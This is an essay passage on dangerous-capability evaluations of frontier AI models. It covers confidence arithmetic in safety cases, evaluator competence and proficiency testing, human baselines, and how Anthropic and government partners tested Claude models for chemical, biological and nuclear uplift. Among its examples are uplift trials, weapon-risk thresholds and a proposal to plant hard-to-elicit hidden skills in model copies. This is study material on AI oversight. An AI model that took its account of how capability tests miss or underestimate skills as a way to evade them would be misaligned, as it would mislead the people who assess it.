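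The fragment has seven components that need a probability: the evidence's support for each of the three claims, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues used the two methods that Assurance 2.0 then offered. One multiplies the probabilities, assuming independence. The other adds up the doubts, which gives a cautious lower limit. With hypothetical figures such as 60% for detection, multiplication gave about 20% confidence in the main claim and the sum of doubts gave zero. Both methods required about 99.3% for each component to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

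The same arithmetic applies to process evidence. Suppose a good evaluation requires competent testers, independence, enough elicitation, the right model version and a sound review, and a reader is 95% sure of each. Multiplying these probabilities gives a q of only 77%, and a low score then leaves an 8.8% probability that the model is dangerous.

But these methods can be too pessimistic. A company that is careful about versions is probably careful about reviews too, so the five are unlikely to be independent. Barrett and colleagues also note that adding any uncertain claim lowers the result, which penalises a developer for making its argument more thorough. They say their figures apply to claims that must all be true, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

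### The dispute over quantified confidence

Many practitioners distrust such calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

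Expert estimates can differ widely. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon describes a panel of twelve experts who estimated how often an example system would fail. Three gave very high failure rates, and the averages of the other nine spanned two or three orders of magnitude. Graydon also examines an alternative, counting how many identified doubts have been eliminated, such as "3 of 4". This avoids invented probabilities, but if nobody has thought of the most serious doubt, the count can look good even when the claim is probably false.

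Barrett and colleagues tried to make estimates more consistent by replacing the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and having them revise their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel gave a 66% probability for the doubt that evaluators may bias their choice of tasks under pressure, with a standard deviation of four percentage points over ten runs. This estimate is repeatable, but all the runs used the same model, so their agreement is poor evidence that 66% is right.

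The most thorough criticism came from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. They had no worked example to reproduce for two of the others, and the example for the last was unsuitable. In one case, an argument covered 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard collapsed, the calculated support for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about its behaviour, the support fell to 0.08.

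Another of their examples is about process evidence itself. One method judged a list of hazards by whether a different person had verified it, whether the team's manager was identified, whether there were attendance records, and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence who worked independently and had complete paperwork. Their work could meet every criterion, since a record of incompetence is also information on competence, and the method could then assign it very high confidence. In the earlier calculation, the paperwork would raise q even though a poor process was just as likely to produce it.

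Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the input numbers. They held that supporters of a method must prove that it works for typical safety analysts, though they did not claim that probability theory was wrong. They suggested testing whether different people get similar results, whether results stay stable when people write different but acceptable arguments for the same system, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The existing evidence was thin, and included an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, who judged a method after seeing a presentation about it.

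Assurance 2.0's authors replied in December 2025 with a new method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts for general use. Instead, the calculation depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another:

- If they address the same doubts in independent ways, the assessor multiplies the doubts. Two claims held with 95% and 90% confidence leave doubts of 5% and 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5%.
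- If they largely overlap, the assessor uses the higher of the two confidence levels and gives no credit for the other claim.
- If they cover separate hazards, the assessor takes a weighted average.
- If each depends on the one before, the assessor multiplies the conditional probabilities. The seven-day response is a case of this type, and the new method still gives it only 21.8%.

The rule for independent claims needs care when the claims are test results. In the earlier example, each of two separate tests alone leaves a 13.6% doubt. Multiplying the doubts gives 1.9%, but Bayes' rule gives 5.5%, because each 13.6% already includes the starting probability of 30% and multiplying them counts it twice.

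Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer to the NASA critique is that assessors must judge the argument logically sound before calculating anything. They would reject the case with 21 hazards because the evidence for one had collapsed. The new formulas also deal better with a second problem. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, but calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With the new formulas, 99.9% confidence in the list gives 89.9% confidence in safety, and 85% gives 76.5%. Assessors would reject an argument with almost no confidence in the list before doing the calculation.

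This answers the examples about arithmetic well, although it relies heavily on the assessors' judgement. It doesn't address the problem of incompetent engineers, whose paperwork could mislead an assessor before any calculation began. The new method is also backed by worked examples, which Graydon and Holloway had considered insufficient, rather than by studies of how well assessors perform with it.

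Bloomfield and Rushby see the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points. One of their examples, with probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air", closely resembles using process evidence. A team tests software, but its procedure for judging the outputs may be faulty. If the specification must first pass a check that it is clear enough to test against, the chance that faulty software passes the test falls from 33% to 13%. But confidence in software that passes rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%, because the example assumes the software was very probably correct before testing.

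## Evaluator competence

To judge whether an evaluation went well, a reader can start with the people who ran it. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014) assess evaluators' competence separately from their independence. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes knowledge of the hazard, skill with models and test software, and skill in measurement, and a team can be strong in one of these and weak in the others.

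### Three competences and the errors they prevent

Someone on the evaluation team has to know the hazard well enough to recognise a dangerous answer. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety and an AI judge scored the same 50 transcripts for how well a model had defended against misuse. The specialists agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked the transcripts in a similar order but scored them 23.8 points higher, and its error was largest where the specialists saw the most serious failures. A team without specialists would have had little reason to doubt the judge.

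Evaluators skilled with models and test software avoid a different error, which is mistaking a fault in the test for a limit of the model. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe two cases from Intercode, a set of hacking tasks. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Each of the two models tested failed all ten attempts at that task.

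Skill in measurement covers sampling, baselines and grading. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four ways of grading the same 2,160 runs of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When an AI judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. If each run has one correct verdict, at least one of the two methods must have been wrong on 21.9% of runs or more. A tester who checked only the judge's consistency would have missed the disagreement.

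### Credentials and track record

Credentials are the easiest evidence of competence to provide. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) required its technical experts to have qualifications such as a finished or nearly finished doctorate in the relevant field, or specific weapons expertise. It also brought in an adjudicator when two experts' scores differed by three or more on an 11-point scale, so its designers evidently expected qualified people to disagree. Training may not prevent such disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health after a 90-minute session to align their standards. They still disagreed, apparently because they worked from different professional frameworks and not because they had misunderstood the task. Credentials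 also tend to cover only one kind of competence, so a doctorate in chemistry is no evidence that its holder can spot a broken test environment.

A track record is better evidence, provided that someone has checked whether the earlier results were right. Such checks are rare for AI evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than the 5% threshold, although some of those differences may be due to chance because the threshold ignores sampling variation. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. An organisation can therefore publish evaluations for years without learning which of them were wrong.

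### Accreditation, reference results and proficiency tests

Testing laboratories in other industries can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory and lists the tests the accreditation covers. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for a laboratory in Bellaterra, Spain, lists electrical tests on components, including car parts, and gives the published method for each. The accreditation recognizes the laboratory's competence only in those tests, not in testing generally.

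This approach is hard to apply to AI because few methods are settled enough to list. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its *Outline* (2025) of a proposed standard for AI testing that the field was developing too rapidly for the standard to be specific or technical. An accreditor could still check an AI evaluator's records, staff training and handling of errors, but it would have much more trouble judging whether the evaluator had the right method for testing, say, a model's ability to design DNA fragments.

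An evaluator can show skill more directly by running a benchmark on a model that others have already tested and checking whether its score matches theirs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own runs, item by item, with those of HELM, a public collection of model evaluations. The two agreed closely on some benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but disagreed substantially on others, so a match on an easy benchmark is weak evidence of skill on a harder one. The evaluator also knows the published score in advance and can keep adjusting its software until its own score matches.

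A blind proficiency test removes that advantage. Several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the answer, and the organiser compares their results. Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) explains that ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons between laboratories. The standard's definition, given in the EU railway agency ERA's glossary entry *Proficiency testing*, also calls for "pre-established criteria", so the organiser can't decide afterwards what counts as a good result. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO, 2023), sets requirements for the organiser's competence and impartiality. Of these kinds of evidence, only a blind test measures how often a laboratory is wrong when it doesn't know the answer.

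### What the International Network asks of evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated tests that someone else has already built, and it asks evaluators to do the following:

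- Define precisely what they want to measure before they run anything, and explain why the chosen test measures it.
- Divide the test items into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score.
- Check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample.
- Keep full logs, along with the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.
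- Read transcripts, particularly of failed or odd runs, and report the uncertainty in the results.
- Compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences.

Using separate data to choose prompts and to report results prevents evaluators from choosing prompts that happen to suit the reported questions. The Network calls failing to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

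Most of this advice concerns software and measurement. The guidance excludes expert assessments, uplift studies, attacks on safeguards and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. These categories include much of the testing that matters for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network plans to focus particularly on agents next. The guidance also sets no qualifications for evaluators, creates no accreditation scheme, and leaves open which steps an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. If an evaluator says it followed the guidance, readers learn which mistakes it tried to avoid, but they would need its logs to check whether it avoided them.

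### The Network's joint tests

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. The first, in October and November 2024, came closest to a comparison between laboratories. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published under the Network's former name, reports how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B. All three ran GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. (The American institute alone ran a third benchmark, in fourteen languages.)

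| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 score (F1) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples. Their first results still differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the corrections, the error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%. In a dangerous capability test, a fault of this kind would make the model look safer than it is.

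The SQuAD2.0 scores varied by more than nine points, but the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, so the gap reflects their methods more than their competence.

The exercise showed that specialist government teams can get clearly different scores on school arithmetic, and that they can find the reason if they see one another's logs. It was not a proficiency test, because the benchmarks were public and the teams met weekly and corrected their work together. It also had only three participants. According to the text of Eurachem's leaflet on the laboratory website LabRulez, sharing one sample among two or three laboratories may give a less comprehensive comparison than a proficiency test.

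Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) used it to study testing in different languages and to compare AI graders with human ones.

The third exercise was the largest. In its cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, E and F, on the 79 Intercode tasks and on 40 harder tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The teams agreed on common starting settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then each team varied different settings. The published analysis therefore compares settings and does not show how far the institutes would have differed on the same test. Most of the changes had little effect. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search of the Intercode logs found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues acknowledge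 that these faults may have led to underestimates of what the models could do.

In the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the tests and participants checked two AI judges against human annotators. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, reports that one judge disagreed with the annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans. The summary also appears to misattribute a fall in accuracy at higher temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to Model F, while the full report's analysis finds it in Model E.

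### Human baselines

A human baseline is the score people get on the same test as the model. In the cyber safety case template, for example, apprentices' scores would ideally set the thresholds. An evaluator's competence in measurement includes recruiting enough of the right people for the baseline.

Suppose that typical apprentices solve 40% of the tasks and a model solves 45%, so the model has reached apprentice level. If the evaluator happens to recruit unusually good apprentices, who solve 55%, the same model scores below them and the developer wrongly concludes that it lacks the capability. If the recruits are bored and solve only 25%, a model that solves 30% scores above them, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards.

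Small samples make such accidents likely. If ten apprentices average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 26–54%. With forty apprentices, it narrows to 34–46%.

Published baselines can be much less thorough than this. For *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a test of whether models can spot hazards in warehouses and similar settings, ten students each answered about 1,000 questions for $15. The "Logistics Expert" score came from one person. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already argued that claims of superhuman language ability lacked adequate grounding and called for full details of how the human scores were obtained. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluator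 recruited them.

Even a careful human baseline depends heavily on who does the tasks. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) includes a small experiment on problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. A task that takes a maintainer one hour could count as a task of 5 to 18 hours if contractors set the baseline.

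In a later note on the method's limits, METR (2026) lists further choices. The estimates leave out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but counting them would have made the tasks look longer. Few people attempted each task, and most of the longer tasks had only an estimated time. Different conventions could change the results by a factor of more than 1.25. A change of that size matters little for METR's main purpose, tracking a trend across task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, but it matters much more to a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

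The motivation of human participants can matter even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis, compares models with the success rates of METR's human participants. METR gives those rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. On this comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 matched humans on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes, according to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The forecast date for human-level performance moved only from early to late 2026.

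On short tasks, incentives may make little difference. In pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), a small bonus for each correct answer to maths questions raised accuracy by only three percentage points. But the tasks that matter for evaluation are getting longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that its original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less and that models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set. Setting a baseline for longer tasks means paying skilled people for days or weeks of work per attempt, which makes large samples expensive.

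### What a proficiency test would look like

No published study appears to show that accredited or more experienced evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities in AI models than other evaluators. There also appears to be no proficiency testing scheme that could supply the data. Trusting an experienced team more is reasonable, but nobody can yet say how much experience lowers the miss rate.

A proficiency test could measure a laboratory's error rate if the organiser knew the right answers. The organiser could train some copies of a model in a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, such as breaking an invented cipher, make the skill hard to bring out, and leave other copies without it. Each laboratory would receive unlabelled copies and report, without contacting the others, which ones had the skill. The organiser could then count misses and false alarms. It could also test knowledge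 of the hazard by asking laboratories to grade answers that a panel of specialists had already graded, and test measurement skill by giving them logs with a deliberate fault to find.

Such a scheme would need far more models to certify good evaluators than to expose poor ones. The worked example of Bayes' rule used a miss rate of 60% for a poor evaluation and 10% for a good one. A laboratory that misses 60% of the time has a 2.6% chance of finding the skill in all four of four models, so four successes are enough to rule out a miss rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% or more with the same confidence would take 29 successes out of 29.

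The results might also overstate every laboratory's competence. Laboratories are likely to try harder when they know they are being graded, so the organiser would have to disguise its models as ordinary commissions. And a skill that the organiser deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that emerged unnoticed during normal training.

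## Domain experts and cleared government partners in CBRN testing

A proficiency scheme of this kind would be hardest to build for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because the organiser often couldn't establish the right answers. In cybersecurity, a tester can see whether the model found the hidden flag, but nobody may lawfully build a biological weapon to test a model's advice. Testers instead use a proxy task, usually a set of questions or a written plan, and someone has to judge whether the answers are right or the plan would succeed.

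Developers lack much of the knowledge they would need to make that judgement. In the United States, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified as soon as anyone produces it, so a company can't simply write an answer key and keep it on its servers. In biology, the missing knowledge is more often tacit. Laboratory workers acquire it by practice and seldom write it down, so a plan can look complete to a reader who has never tried the procedure.

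There are also fewer qualified judges as models improve. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" in developing a new weapon. Only people near that level can recognise advice of that quality, and few of them are available to grade AI models.

### Firms that write and grade the tests

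Developers get much of this expertise from outside. SecureBio, which built the DNA screening test, also wrote a virology test with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Anthropic worked with SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the scientific contractor Signature Science to develop two longer tasks on planning the whole process of obtaining a pathogen. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished data on biological sequences and graded the models' designs. Specialist firms also develop tests that are not tied to one developer. Ackerman and colleagues (2025), from Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, piloted a benchmark for bacterial threats.

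The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supplement the developer's expertise and staff. When a system card lists several specialist partners, it matters which purpose each one served, because a firm that writes or grades a test makes the score more credible but has not necessarily examined the conclusion the developer draws from it.

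*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a commentary by outside readers, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomy. Specialists had contributed to many of the tests, but apparently nobody outside the company had checked its risk determination.

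### What government partners test and what they publish

Government agencies can use information that companies may not have. In February 2024, Anthropic began a formal partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks and gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic said in 2025 that it did not publish the results.

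The partners did publish work on a safeguard. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, and Anthropic used it to build an automatic filter. In a test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. These results don't show how much the model knows about nuclear weapons, because they measure only the filter.

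The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, has a broader role. It signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 and three months later set up an interagency taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The taskforce brought in the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health so that specialists in each hazard could work on the same tests. The announcement listed the members and the subjects they would cover but included no results for any model.

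The American institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint report in November 2024 on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. For later models, the only public information has often been a short statement in the developer's system card that the institutes had carried out tests.

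AISI has published more about its methods, describing a three-tier system in which worrying results from one tier lead to the next. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days. If they suggest an increase in dangerous capability, staff spend one to two weeks on tailored elicitation and some expert probing. The top tier, which can take several weeks, includes full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift trial. Experts write the marking rubrics, and AISI calibrates its AI graders against experts' scores.

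AISI advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and considered the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. Testing by AISI therefore does not imply approval.

AISI also published a trends report in December 2025 with results from about two years of testing. It found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus when they had an AI model and the internet as when they had the internet alone. The report does not link its results to named models, so it is useful evidence about the direction of the field but can't fill a gap in a safety case for a particular model.

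### Written tests and the Opus 4 uplift trial

Experts supplied both the questions and the human baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), an automated test. Virologists wrote its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many of them with images, and chose problems whose answers are hard to look up. Test-takers must identify every true statement in a list and get no partial credit. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025.

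Anthropic treats a score at or above the experts' average as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, more than twice that average, but so did its two recent predecessors, and the test no longer separates the models reliably. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful.

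An uplift trial comes closer to misuse than a VCT score does, because it measures what people can do with a model's help rather than what the model can answer. In the trial that Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

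| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 |

The groups were small, and the scores within each varied widely. Anthropic still introduced stronger protections with Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Anthropic described the protections as a precaution.

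The trial compared groups experimentally, but each score was an expert's opinion of a written plan. Nobody carried out the plans, which would have been illegal. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write plans that specialists rated more highly. It is evidence that those people came closer to a weapon only to the extent that the ratings predict success in a laboratory.

### The randomised laboratory trial

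In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether written advice from AI models helps novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five tasks in a physical laboratory, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models available in mid-2025. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core set of tasks that together resembled the workflow for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

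Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that fell just short of significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

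The study has unusually good process evidence. Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance, used independent adjudicators to judge success, and fixed their statistical plan before learning which group was which. These steps make it hard to choose a favourable outcome after seeing the data, but they don't make up for the trial's small size. So few people completed the core set that a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of 9 percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of 6, which would almost double it.

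The result should lower confidence in expert judgements based on written work. By mid-2025, the best models were outscoring most virologists on the VCT, and paper-based trials had found that AI helped novices greatly, but in the laboratory the benefit was small or absent. The models may have lacked practical knowledge that written tests don't capture, or the novices may not have known what to ask or how to act on the answers. In either case, an expert who inferred from a good answer that a novice could carry it out would often have been wrong.

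This mistake exaggerates danger, so the trial gives no reason to doubt a low score on a written test. The trial is also a poor basis for reassurance about the models of late 2026, because they are more than a year newer and people have had more practice using models. The participants were also novices, whereas CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that can hire people with laboratory skills. Such a team might benefit most from the help with design and planning that models already provide.

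A future trial could measure the experts' reliability by asking a panel to read each participant's written plan before the laboratory work began and predict whether that person would succeed. The organisers could then count how often the panel predicted failure for someone who succeeded. No published CBRN evaluation appears to report this error rate for its graders.

### Opus 5.5 and the lower threshold

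Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having this capability and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic has not shown that its models cross this threshold. In the card for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model did, and that it was treating its models "conservatively". The test results mostly suggested that Mythos 5.1 did. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and it scored far above the experts' average on the VCT. Only its DNA screening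 result fell below the threshold for that test.

The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that such scores mean a novice could succeed. But Anthropic doesn't need to resolve that doubt to make its decision, because it assumes the model has the capability and relies on safeguards. If that assumption is wrong, the main harm is that filters will unnecessarily block some legitimate biologists. The quality of the capability tests matters much less here than for CB-2, where Anthropic still bases its argument on the model's limitations.

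### What the higher threshold requires

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the CB-2 threshold once applied to any model able to "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, but now applies only to models able to "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

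The difference between the two definitions could affect a decision. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under the older wording, that belief might have been enough to put the model over the threshold. Knowing how skilled the testers were would not help a reader choose between the definitions.

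### Measurement and opinion in the Mythos 5.1 card

The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes in detail how Anthropic applies the new wording. Its evidence comes partly from scoring answers against known results and partly from asking people what they think.

| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants | Comparison with unpublished laboratory data |
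| Predicting the function of RNA sequences | Above the 90th percentile of the same participants | Comparison with unpublished laboratory data |
| Predicting whether a harmless virus's shell will assemble | Better than a specialised biological model used as the baseline | Comparison with unpublished laboratory data |
| Biology experts' rating of uplift | Median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Expert opinion |
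| Chemistry experts' rating of uplift | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; one gave it 0 | Expert opinion |
| Planning exercise with biologists | Graders could not reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones | Expert opinion |
| Usefulness in the planning exercise | Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model | Participants' opinion |

The model passed at least one threshold for notable capability on each of the automated tests relevant to CB-2. Anthropic describes these tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A poor result would have been a reason to think that the model lacked the capability, but a good one doesn't show that it can replace a leading weapons specialist. The decision therefore depends on other evidence.

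That other evidence was almost entirely expert opinion. Anthropic based its conclusion on four weaknesses that people had noticed while working with the model: it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave estimates and laboratory plans with unjustified confidence. These are plausible reasons why a model could not replace a leading specialist. They are also hard to score automatically, which explains why Anthropic relies on experts to find them.

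The outside review estimates that the panel may have had fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic emphasised that no expert had yet rated a model at the level of a "world-leading expert", the top score for uplift. But if one in five qualified experts would give that rating, a random panel of nine would still have a 13% chance of including none of them, and a panel of three a 51% chance. The chemists' ratings also ranged from no useful help to the level of a knowledgeable specialist, which suggests that the choice of experts could change the result.

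The planning exercise was less reassuring than the ratings. Frontier Design Group gave five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. In a sense they substituted for specialists, although the task was defensive and the specialists were not necessarily world leaders. Five teams are too few to show how far the finding would extend to weapons.

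Anthropic reports that most of its experts used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, which it suspects had somewhat worse judgement than the final version. It found similar weaknesses in the final version, but the difference between versions modestly lowered its confidence.

### From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. The CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 relied heavily on comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that the two models differed only modestly across its tests, and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This comparison is reasonable if the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was right, but if the experts missed something in that model, the same mistake could carry over to Opus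 5.5.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes evidence from its system card, including two planning exercises with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first and fourteen in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

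All of these figures are opinions expressed as numbers. The 15 working days, for example, is an estimate, because the quoted results include no group that attempted the task without the model. Assuming eight-hour working days, it implies that the model made the work about seven and a half times faster, but only a control group could show whether that is right. The feasibility scores matter most for the decision, since a low score suggests that the model's help still doesn't lead to a workable plan. But they also depend on graders' predictions of what would happen in practice.

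Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement took the model past the threshold, but he objects to the method. Each new model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic finds that the familiar weaknesses remain and concludes that the threshold has not been crossed. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around those weaknesses, abruptly expanding what people can do with a model. He is not convinced that these tests would reveal that change in advance.

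Anthropic's findings give this objection some support. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that better prompting and software around the model partly corrected its weaknesses, but gaps in knowledge and in generating ideas remained despite persistent effort. A panel can report only what its members achieved with the methods they tried. If an outsider later finds a method that makes up for the model's poor judgement, the panel's ratings will be out of date even though the model hasn't changed. More qualified experts would reduce this risk but couldn't rule out a technique that none of them knew.

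### When the reader gets only testimony

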